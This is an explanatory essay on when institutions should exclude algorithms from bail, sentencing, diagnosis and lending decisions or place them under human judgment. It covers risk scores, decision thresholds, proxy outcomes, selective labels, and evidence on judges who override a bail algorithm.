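# When to keep AI out of high-stakes decisions or place it under human judgment, and how fear of blame makes people defer to algorithms

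## How algorithms take part in sentencing, diagnosis and lending

Courts, hospitals and lenders use algorithms to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, a patient is to have cancer, or a borrower is to default. These estimates inform high-stakes decisions, meaning decisions about a particular person that can seriously harm them and are hard to reverse. Examples include prison sentences, diagnoses and loan refusals. A human usually still makes the final decision, but institutions have to decide whether the algorithm should play any part in it and, if so, what the human's role should be.

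*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug possession charges, two traffic violations and a gun charge. At his bail hearing, Judge Megan Thornton had to choose between letting him wait for trial at home and holding him unless he could pay. She set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay it and spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial.

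Judges make bail decisions quickly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), an economist's study of Kentucky's bail system between 2011 and 2013, reports that a court officer describes the case to the judge over the phone and the judge decides within a few minutes. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026), by a law professor, reports that hearing officers in Harris County, Texas, handled up to forty-five people in a sitting, at one to two minutes each. The judge or officer works from a thin file and, in many places, a risk score.

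### How a risk score is built

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) publishes the whole formula for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each factor carries a whole number of points, and the points go into three separate sums for missing court, a new arrest, and a new violent arrest.

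Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed court dates last year and three years ago. For his risk of missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 2 for last year's missed date and 1 for the older one. The total of 5 converts to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. For his risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for last year's missed date. That total of 7 also converts to a 5. His violence total is 2, below the 4 that triggers a warning flag.

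That is the entire calculation, and anyone could do it by hand, although APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid this to avoid mistakes.

The weights came from old court records. According to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, the foundation now called Arnold Ventures collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half of them. In the rest, courts had detained the person or the data had gaps. The developers then ran a regression, a statistical method that measures how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome while holding the other facts fixed.

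In the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, most people who scored 5 out of 6 for missing court or for new arrests did not miss court or get arrested, respectively. A release chart from Tuolumne County, California (2024) shows that 69 percent of people with a 5 for missing court appeared, and 55 percent of people with a 5 for new arrests were not arrested. Even the highest risk label can correspond to a much lower risk. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* reports that in the federal courts' own pretrial tool, fewer than 20 percent of people in the highest of five risk groups are charged with a new offense. A judge who reads "level 5 of 5" as an 80 percent chance overestimates the risk at least fourfold.

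Breast screening uses a similar kind of score. Transpara, a commercial program, rates each mammogram from 1 to 10. It is a neural network whose weights come from training on images, so they cannot be written out as a short table of points. Screening programmes ordinarily have two readers for every examination. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

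In lending, as McKay describes, an algorithm estimates how likely an applicant is to default, the firm may advise its staff to refuse applicants whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and an employee often makes the final decision. The estimate is based on past borrowers and can't draw on applicants the lender turned away, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

Doctors and court staff now also consult language models, which do not produce a score. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81 percent of physicians in its 2026 survey used AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. That figure covers every kind of AI, and most of the use is not for diagnosis. Becker's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* reports that 39 percent of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care,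 while 17 percent used it for help with diagnosis.

The best available figures on judges' use of AI come from Jaitley and Linna's *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that the survey went to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in late 2025, and that more than 60 percent of the 112 who replied had used a generative AI tool in their judicial work. Judges and their staff mostly used the tools for legal research, and only 22.4 percent of judges used them weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Because so few judges replied, the true share of users could be much higher or lower.

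A language model answers in prose. If a doctor asks one whether a patient with chest pain can go home, the reply may well mix an estimate of the risk with advice on what to do, even though nobody at the hospital has decided how much risk is acceptable.

### Predictions, recommendations and the cut-off between them

A prediction is an estimate of how likely an outcome is. A recommendation is an action, and to get from one to the other somebody has to pick a cut-off. Albright argues that people lump the two together under the word "algorithm", and separates four arrangements:

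1. No algorithm. The judge, doctor or loan officer works from the file.
2. Prediction only. The person also gets an estimate, with no advice attached. Kentucky's bail judges worked this way before June 2011, when court officers could mention a defendant's risk level on the phone.
3. Prediction with a recommendation. From June 2011 a Kentucky law advised judges not to require money for release when the risk level was low or moderate. A judge could still refuse by giving a reason, and a couple of words would do.
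4. A rule that decides. The score settles the matter and no person weighs the case.

Real systems can fit more than one of these categories. In MASAI, radiologists still made the diagnosis, but the score determined how many of them read each image. Medicine also has a clearer example of a deciding rule. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes that tested a system for detecting eye disease, with no specialist checking its readings at the point of care.

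The cut-off is a policy choice, and the same scores can lead to very different decisions. Under Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the 21-year-old with two 5s goes home with phone check-ins and court reminders. Tuolumne County would also release him, but with monthly check-ins and monthly checks of his criminal record. Under the City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same two 5s put him in the top risk level, and he faces a detention hearing.

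APPR would object to the New Orleans version. Local officials fill in every box of these charts, but APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* rules out recommending detention in them. APPR also avoids the word "recommendation". Its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls the listed conditions "presumptive", meaning a starting point for a judge who has no further information. The distinction is fair in principle, but it may make little difference to a judge with two minutes, because the sheet names an action either way.

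Kentucky's law shows the same thing with a single number. The state's older risk tool ran from 0 to 24 points, and the law advised release without money bail for everyone below 14, which covered 90 percent of cases. Judges had been granting such release in only 32 percent. Albright works out that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them to be harsher. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so it picked 14. (The advice did change what judges decided.)

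### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a prediction of a harm that would not have happened or a disease that isn't there. A false negative is a harm or a disease that the prediction missed.

In bail, a false positive is a defendant whom the court detains as a risk but who would have returned to court and committed no crime. He may lose his job. Detention also makes people more likely to plead guilty for reasons unrelated to guilt, by 25 percent in one study that Smith cites. A false negative is a defendant released on a low score who then commits a crime or skips court. In lending, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. In breast screening, a false positive means anxiety for a healthy woman and possibly an unnecessary invasive procedure, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection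 in population-based mammography screening* notes. A false negative is a missed cancer that goes untreated until it is found another way.

Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, and no cut-off on this scale brings both close to zero. For example, a court might have 100 defendants who score 5 for risk of a new arrest and 100 who score 6. On the Tuolumne County chart, 55 percent of people who scored 5 and 47 percent of those who scored 6 stayed free of arrest. If these defendants behaved the same way, detaining both groups would jail 102 people who would not have been arrested. Detaining only the 6s would lower that number to 47, but 45 of the people released would be arrested.

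In bail and lending, the two errors also differ in whether anyone can detect them. McKay observes that a mistake is visible only after the lenient choice. Nobody can check whether a man in jail would have appeared for trial. In breast screening, both errors can often be detected. Further tests can clear a woman after a false alarm, and many missed cancers surface before the next round as "interval cancers". *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes how researchers in Norway picked out mammograms that an AI had placed in its riskiest 5 percent and confirmed through two later screening rounds that the women had no cancer.

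Even so, a system that performs well overall can miss many cancers. In the comparison of Transpara versions, the newer one gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had caught, but to only 44.5 percent of the interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers may not have been visible on the image.

### Keeping the algorithm out, or keeping it under someone

Exclusion means giving the algorithm no part in the decision. Some judges exclude language models. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 20 percent of the judges who answered the federal survey formally prohibit AI in their chambers.

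Subordination means that an algorithm informs a person who makes the decision, gives the reasons and can depart from the algorithm's recommendation, which is called an override. The best-known defence of subordination in sentencing comes from the ruling in the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to charges arising from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with a secret formula, had rated him high risk on every measure, and his sentence included at least six years in prison. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score had been one piece of information among many and had not determined the punishment, as The Appeal explains.

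A court's description of its own reasoning may not settle whether the score determined the outcome, because a judge who could depart from the score but never does is hard to distinguish from a rule of always following it.

Keeping an algorithm out of a decision doesn't guarantee careful judgment either. Harris County's hearing officers used a schedule that listed a bail amount for each offence. In 2015 they lowered the listed amount in 7.2 percent of cases and raised it in 10.7 percent, and the judges who reviewed their decisions changed them in fewer than 1 percent of misdemeanor cases, as Smith reports from the court record. Anyone who wants to remove a risk score should first look at how officials would decide without it.

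### Three reasons for following a score

The case file doesn't show why a person followed an algorithm's recommendation, but the right response depends heavily on the reason.

Reliance on an algorithm is justified when a person follows it because the evidence supports doing so. For example, a radiologist sees that a mammogram has a top score and knows that most detectable cancers fall in that group, so she looks again at an area she had passed over and finds a mass. Sánchez uses the term "calibrated reliance" for a clinician's general habit of forming a view first, treating the algorithm's output as one piece of evidence, and checking any disagreement.

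Automation bias means following a recommendation against the available evidence, out of trust or inattention. For example, late in a long session, the same radiologist might see a low score, skim the image and miss a lump she would have caught on her own. Sánchez finds signs of this in small or simulated studies, where readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Blame-driven deference comes from fear of the consequences. A therapist may be confident that a student can safely go home, but keep the student in care because the software has flagged a high risk and she can imagine the questions afterwards. A school therapist quoted by Albright put the worry this way: "you're just going to let them go?" Such deference can lead to the right decision when the score happens to be right. It becomes over-deference when her evidence as a whole, including the score, favours letting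 the student leave.

Training on the tool's error rates might help the radiologist. It would do little for the therapist, who already thinks the score is wrong.

### What to ask before using the tool

APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* has local officials map how they make pretrial decisions, and which laws apply, to work out where a risk score might help. A hospital or bank could do the same for its own decisions.

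An institution first needs to know whether the algorithm's prediction answers the question the official has to decide. A score that predicts missed court dates, however accurate, is little use to a judge worried about violence. If the prediction does fit, the institution needs to know who does better: the person, the algorithm, or the two together. It then has to ask whether a person must make the judgment even if the algorithm would make fewer mistakes. Finally, it needs to check whether the law forbids the tool or requires a human to review its output. An institution with an in-house lawyer could check for an outright ban first.

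The institution should also work out what will happen to an employee who turns out to be wrong after overriding the score, and to one who turns out to be wrong after following it. If only the first gets into trouble, staff have a reason to follow the score even when they can see that it's mistaken.

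## Check whether the prediction answers the question being decided

Before asking how accurate a risk score is, an institution should write down the decision the score will inform, including the available choices, the legal purpose, the outcome that matters, and the consequences of each kind of error. Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose a similar exercise in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They list questions to prompt discussion of whether the predictive task is legitimate.

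The question in a bail decision is fairly easy to specify. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the judge's choices as release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. According to Albright, the legal purpose is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) adds that judges may consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and can't hold someone for refusing to admit guilt. The judge therefore needs to know what this person would do if released, and a forecast is at least the right kind of answer to that question.

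### The threshold rule

Start with just two choices, release and detention, and let p be the probability of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant. Release costs nothing if he behaves and the full cost of misconduct if he doesn't, so on average it costs p × (cost of misconduct). Detention costs the same whatever he would have done. Detention is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × (cost of misconduct) > cost of detention,

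or, dividing both sides,

p > (cost of detention) ÷ (cost of misconduct).

That ratio is the decision threshold, the probability above which the harsher action makes sense. If detention does 4 units of harm and misconduct does 10, the threshold is 40 percent. Releasing a defendant with a 30 percent risk does 3 units of harm on average, less than the 4 from detaining him, so he should be released. At a 50 percent risk, release does 5 units of harm on average, so he should be detained.

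Only the ratio matters, whatever the units. Anyone who picks 0.40 accepts detaining ten people to prevent misconduct by four of them. That tradeoff is probably easier to debate than the price of a week in jail.

The threshold depends on which harms are counted and which misconduct the score predicts. The rule above counts detention as a harm even for people who would have offended. Someone who counts only needless detention would compare 4 × (1 − p) with 10 × p, and get a threshold of about 0.29. If a missed court date does only 2 units of harm, the threshold under the original rule is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. No probability exceeds 1, so the court should never jail anyone just to prevent a missed date. If a violent crime does 100 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.04. Kentucky's older tool combined missed dates and new arrests into a single prediction, so courts could not use it to apply a separate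 threshold to each.

Leaving out an option can also change the decision. Suppose we assign a harm of 10 to a new arrest, 4 to detention, and 1 to supervision, and that supervision halves the risk of arrest. Supervision then does the least expected harm when the risk without it is between 20 and 60 percent. On Tuolumne County's chart, people with new-arrest scores of 5 and 6 had arrest rates of 45 and 53 percent. A judge choosing only between release and detention, with a threshold of 40 percent, would jail both groups, but under these hypothetical values she would supervise them instead if she had that option.

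The judge also needs a probability, but Kentucky's judges heard only "low", "moderate" or "high". Even a published rate may not fit the local population. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that in some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to develop the tool. Judges who relied on a cut-off based on the original rates would detain far too many people there.

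For bail, a legislature or another accountable public body should decide how much weight to give each kind of error. It should do so openly and before the cases arrive, because the losses fall on defendants, their families and possible victims. Albright uses a threshold of the same form to explain how judges behave, but the weights in her model reflect the judge's private losses, mainly damage to reputation. The vendor is no better placed than the judge to set the weights. Wang and colleagues warn that agencies often fail to notice that buying a tool hands policy decisions to its developer.

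A private lender normally considers only its own gains and losses. If it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default, it should refuse applicants whose risk of default is above 10 percent. This calculation leaves out the harm to rejected applicants who would have repaid, unless a law makes the lender account for it.

### When the measured outcome is a stand-in

Developers can only train an algorithm on outcomes that somebody recorded. The recorded outcome is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing the institution cares about. Wang and colleagues set out the pairs for several deployed tools:

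| Tool | What the institution wants to know | What the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Risk if released before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Maltreatment of a child | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals within two years |
| Upstart (lending) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
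| ImpactPro (health care) | Medical risk | Health care costs |

Arrest is a poor measure of crime because many crimes never lead to an arrest, and because police watch some people more closely than others. Suppose 20 percent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime, and police catch half of them in the first neighbourhood but only a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are then 10 percent and 5 percent, so an algorithm that forecasts arrest perfectly will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. Wang and colleagues point out that in the United States this error is likely to disadvantage Black defendants.

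The best-known example is a commercial program that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. The program predicted what a patient's care would cost. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on treating them. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

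An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this because the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the result concerns one algorithm at one academic medical center, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. Hospitals record illness as well as spending, so a developer can predict illness instead. No court has a complete record of the crimes that released defendants commit, so a developer can't replace arrests with crimes in the same way. Missed court dates are a better target because courts record them, though the record doesn't show whether a defendant fled or couldn't get off work.

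Diagnostic algorithms can also predict a proxy for what the hospital wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that predict the diagnosis a radiologist makes in the moment, when the hospital wants her considered judgment. If developers train an algorithm on those diagnoses, it reproduces her mistakes as well as her skill. A hospital can ask whether the training labels came from radiologists' readings or from cancers that later tests confirmed.

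### When the decision doesn't turn on a forecast

*Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) observes that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. This is defensible for bail, because the law makes risk the issue. In sentencing, however, a 70 percent chance that a burglar will reoffend doesn't determine how much punishment he deserves for this burglary, and a forecast that was 95 percent accurate wouldn't either. Whether desert should govern sentencing is a separate moral question. A court that also sentences to protect the public could use the forecast for that purpose, provided it decides separately what the burglar deserves.

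In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues proposed predicting which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, so that the operations could go to people who would live to benefit. By their figures, which Wang and colleagues quote, substituting other patients for the riskiest 10 percent would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year. Nearly four in five postponements would therefore be based on a wrong forecast. That might still be worthwhile if waiting does little harm, but the harm depends on how much pain a patient is in and what risk she would accept, and a prediction of death measures neither.

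### When the decision changes the outcome

Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a good weather forecast, because carrying one doesn't affect the chance of rain. Kleinberg and his co-authors used this example to argue that many policy problems need only a prediction. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such problem among the applications they examined. They cite research in which higher bail raised the likelihood of reoffending, and note that a higher loan premium can lower the chance of repayment. A lender that charges risky borrowers more can therefore cause more of them to default, and may take the defaults as proof that the score was right.

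Past treatment can distort a forecast in the opposite direction. One algorithm for hospital readmission rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They were readmitted less often because doctors were more likely to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital skipped intensive care for these patients because of their low scores, it would remove the treatment that had lowered their risk.

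The official usually needs an estimate of how much each option would change the outcome. Two defendants might each have a 40 percent chance of missing court and so get the same score. If the first loses track of dates, a text reminder would cut his risk to 10 percent, but it would do nothing for the second if he plans to leave the state. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminders alone reduced missed court dates. Officials can easily overlook that option when they ask only whom to detain.

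Education offers some evidence on how much prediction alone helps an institution. Liu and colleagues describe an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which suggested that the system had little or no effect. They also describe a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The students and study designs differed, so the comparison proves little about why one programme worked. But institutions should ask for tests like the Georgia State trial, which evaluated the prediction together with the help that followed it.

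### The outcomes nobody sees

Courts never see how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when records contain outcomes only for people who received one kind of treatment.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same risk score. Judges release 600 of them, and police rearrest 120, or 20 percent of those released. The other 400 stay in jail. If judges had released all 1,000, the rearrest rate could have been anywhere from 12 percent (120 in 1,000), if none of those 400 were rearrested, to 52 percent (520 in 1,000), if all of them were. If the threshold is 40 percent, the court can't tell from these records alone whether the group falls above or below it.

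The extremes are unlikely, but settling on 20 percent means assuming that the detained would have behaved like the released. That assumption is sound only if judges chose more or less at random between people with the same score. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that release decisions likely depend on information missing from the data. For example, a man who threatens a witness in the corridor can have the same file as a man whose employer comes to vouch for him.

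Lenders have the same problem. Say a bank gets 1,000 applications, makes 700 loans, and sees 35 defaults. Its default rate is 5 percent, but the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 3.5 to 33.5 percent, because the bank doesn't know how many of the 300 people it refused would have defaulted. Lenders often use "reject inference", where they fit a model to the borrowers they accepted and treat its estimates as outcomes for the people they refused. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses a version of this method and states that average error can't be determined without further assumptions. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the same problem in diagnostic testing, child welfare and hiring.

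Differences between officials can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that decision-makers may treat the same case differently, so a defendant whom one judge would detain might have gone free under another. Suppose cases reach judges more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 900 of her 1,000 defendants, of whom police rearrest 225. Her range runs only from 22.5 to 32.5 percent, depending on how many of the 100 she detained would have been rearrested. Since her defendants resemble everyone else's, the court can apply that range to the whole group, and the entire range is now below 0.40. Angelova and colleagues use random-like assignment in this way. Their main method extends the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if everyone went free. As a check, they extrapolate only as far as the most lenient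 judge and calculate bounds for the rest.

A lender can also approve a random sample of people it would normally refuse and absorb the losses, though a court could hardly do the same with defendants it believes to be violent. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a method for ranking which missing outcomes are worth the cost of collecting.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and their co-authors, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, think these problems are serious enough to reverse the burden of proof. They criticize predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term doesn't cover software that applies a fixed benefits rule.

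They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight consequential ones, including the four in the table above. They checked each for seven flaws. Three are stand-in outcomes, decisions that alter outcomes, and mismatched training data. The other four are that social outcomes are hard to predict at all, that a calibrated score can't give equal error rates to groups with different underlying rates, that people have no real way to contest a result, and that they can game the inputs. For instance, the COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether defendants agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and they can easily guess the safe answer.

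Developers justify these tools by claiming accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The argument is that the seven flaws undercut those claims, and that they come from the way anyone builds such a tool, so a new product will probably have them too. Fixing them tends to remove the tool's advantage. A proper appeals process, for example, needs the staff that the tool was supposed to save. At present, civil society has to show that a tool causes harm, so the burden should move to the developer, who should have to show that the tool avoids the flaws before anyone uses it.

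The evidence is strongest for COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. For each, Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of six flaws and partial evidence of the seventh. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all seven entries are partial or circumstantial. Some of the partial entries across their table rest on related tools or on their own analysis. They reasonably attribute these gaps largely to companies' secrecy, but missing evidence doesn't prove a flaw. They also chose the eight cases for their consequences and available documentation, so the sample can't show how common the flaws are. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they call the practice "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract of the 2024 version they argue that the concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms".

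Even in the draft, the presumption allows exceptions. The authors would demand less of a travel agency choosing whom to send adverts, and more where the harm is severe, the person can't go elsewhere, or the decision imposes a burden. Bail meets all three conditions. They also accept that a tool may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. They say their critique applies less to very simple models and to scores that a human weighs among other factors, which describes many of the tools in courts.

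One objection is that human decisions rest on the same proxies. A bail judge without a risk score still reads a list of arrests, and she too sees outcomes only for the people she released. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes a justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a key problem is judges responding to noise as if it were signal. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues show in a theoretical model that algorithms can reduce discrimination compared with humans making all the decisions, though the result depends on the model's assumptions.

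This reply refutes any argument that a flawed proxy is reason enough to return the decision to an unaided judge. Wang and colleagues mostly don't argue this. They concede that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and their alternatives include simple public rules, such as the age and job categories for early Covid vaccines in the United States. Simple rules have defects too. Liu and colleagues cite research on housing vouchers whose priority categories mixed health needs with old ideas about who counts as the "deserving poor".

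The case for human judgment is stronger when the person can ask a better question than the one the algorithm was built to answer. A judge, for example, can find out why a defendant missed his last hearing and offer him a lift to the next one. If she has only two minutes and a list of arrests, she probably won't, and her judgment will have the same defect as the score.

### Findings that justify exclusion

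An institution should exclude an algorithm, however accurate, if its forecast has no bearing on the choice, as when a court is deciding only how much punishment an offence deserves.

The institution should also exclude a tool whose proxy misstates the real outcome by different amounts for different groups, if the error is large enough to change decisions and no better measure is available. If a better measure is available, such as illness instead of spending, the institution should not use the tool until the developer has rebuilt it with that measure and retested it. In both cases, the institution has to check whatever replaces the tool, because a judge who relies on the same arrest records will carry the same bias into her decisions.

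If nobody can show that the harsher action reduces the harm, decision-makers shouldn't use the score to justify that action. The same score might still be fine for choosing who gets a text reminder, where a false positive results in one unnecessary message.

When unseen outcomes mean that the plausible range for a group extends above and below the threshold, or when no accountable body has decided how much weight the threshold should give each kind of error, the institution should drop the recommendation. It could still keep the prediction to inform the person deciding, as long as the sheet shows the whole range and not just a single number.

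## Compare the person, the algorithm and the two together

Even when a prediction fits the decision, an institution still has to choose who has the final say. A person placed over the algorithm can correct its mistakes, which is the usual argument for human oversight, but she can also overrule it when it is right. The institution should find out which she does more often.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read the same 100 X-rays. The AI gets 85 right and the radiologist gets 73. They are both right on 65 and both wrong on 7, so they disagree on the other 28, where the AI is right 20 times and the radiologist 8 times. The radiologist then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision. If she picks the right answer in every disagreement, the pair gets 93. If she tosses a coin each time, they get 79 on average. If she always sticks to her own reading, they get 73, no better than she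 did alone. To match the AI, she has to choose correctly in 20 of the 28 disagreements.

The hospital needs all three scores: hers, the AI's and the pair's. A pair that gets 79 does better than the radiologist alone, so the vendor can truthfully say that the AI improves her work. But the same pair does worse than the AI alone, so her overrides do more harm than good. The scores also have to come from the same cases, since a radiologist who gets the hard X-rays will look worse than an AI that gets the easy ones. (This example treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, the hospital should weight the errors accordingly.)

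### Judges who override a risk score

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known case for using algorithms in bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, published as a journal article in 2018. Their algorithm splits past defendants into groups, for example by age and then by number of earlier arrests. It builds many sets of these splits and combines them into one forecast. Angelova and colleagues cite the work as showing that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone.

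That result doesn't cover a judge who sees the score and can depart from it. Angelova and colleagues studied this arrangement in a 2025 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a recommendation. The recommendation was to detain if the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

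A judge who jails almost everyone will see few rearrests, but that makes her strict, not skilled. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. The effect of her overrides is then

misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released.

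If the first rate is 18 percent and the second is 15 percent, her overrides added 3 percentage points of misconduct.

Selective labels make the second rate hard to find, because the algorithm would have released some people the judge jailed, and no one knows what they would have done if released. Assuming the best and worst possible outcomes for those people gives a range too wide to be useful, with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

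The researchers used the court's rota to get around this. The court runs day and night with about 60 judges rotating through it, so people arrested at the same time and place get a strict or lenient judge more or less by chance. The researchers extended the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to the point where everyone is released, and repeated this for defendants below each of several cut-offs on the score. This gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range they needed.

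Angelova and colleagues use this method to estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random.

The first estimate is fairly reliable, with a standard error of about 6 points. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for everyone else, they still found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse. The comparison with random release is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

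Among people the judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were rearrested, but the estimated rate for all defendants is only 14.7 percent. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the misconduct rate, even though the number of cases would rise. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 went on to misconduct, and releasing all 100 would bring that to nearly 15. The 17 people in jail would have added only one or two cases, a rate of roughly 9 percent. As a group, they seem to have been less risky than the people the judges released. The 9 percent is imprecise, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 could move it as low as 3 percent or as high as 15.

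Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers allowed for goals other than reducing overall misconduct. A judge might, for example, tolerate missed court dates and concentrate on preventing violence. When the researchers weighted each offence by its estimated social cost, 91 percent of judges did worse, and the results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only violent arrests. The judges weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did among defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the more accurate judges tended to be the fairer ones.

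A more difficult objection is that the study scores judges on recorded arrests, which is also what the algorithm predicts. A judge who rightly gives less weight to arrests from a heavily policed neighbourhood could look unskilled by this measure. The result for missed court dates avoids this problem, but it can't settle the question for crime.

The study also has no judges who worked without the score. It shows that most judges would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking of defendants, but it can't show whether seeing the score improved or worsened their decisions. A court deciding whether to remove its risk tool would need to know that too.

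### What separated the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm at about the same rate as the others, at the same points on the scale, and for defendants who looked much the same on the facts the algorithm used. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict who was good at overriding. The only trait that did was a career in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

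To find the source of the difference, the researchers built a model for each group of judges that predicted whom they would release, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The better judges seem to have made good use of extra information, and the weaker ones to have mostly added noise.

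Much of that information was on the same report. The judges usually decided before the hearing, which took less than five minutes by video. The report also listed facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, whether he had a telephone number, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was closely related to risk. They were more willing to release people with an aggravating factor on the report, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors did predict misconduct.

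The two groups also set different conditions for release. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money. The better judges were about 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and about 13 points more likely to order supervision. If the better judges' conditions prevented some misconduct, part of their advantage came from choosing more useful conditions, and a court could get that benefit without better forecasting. The study treats each decision as release or detention, so it can't separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of better forecasting.

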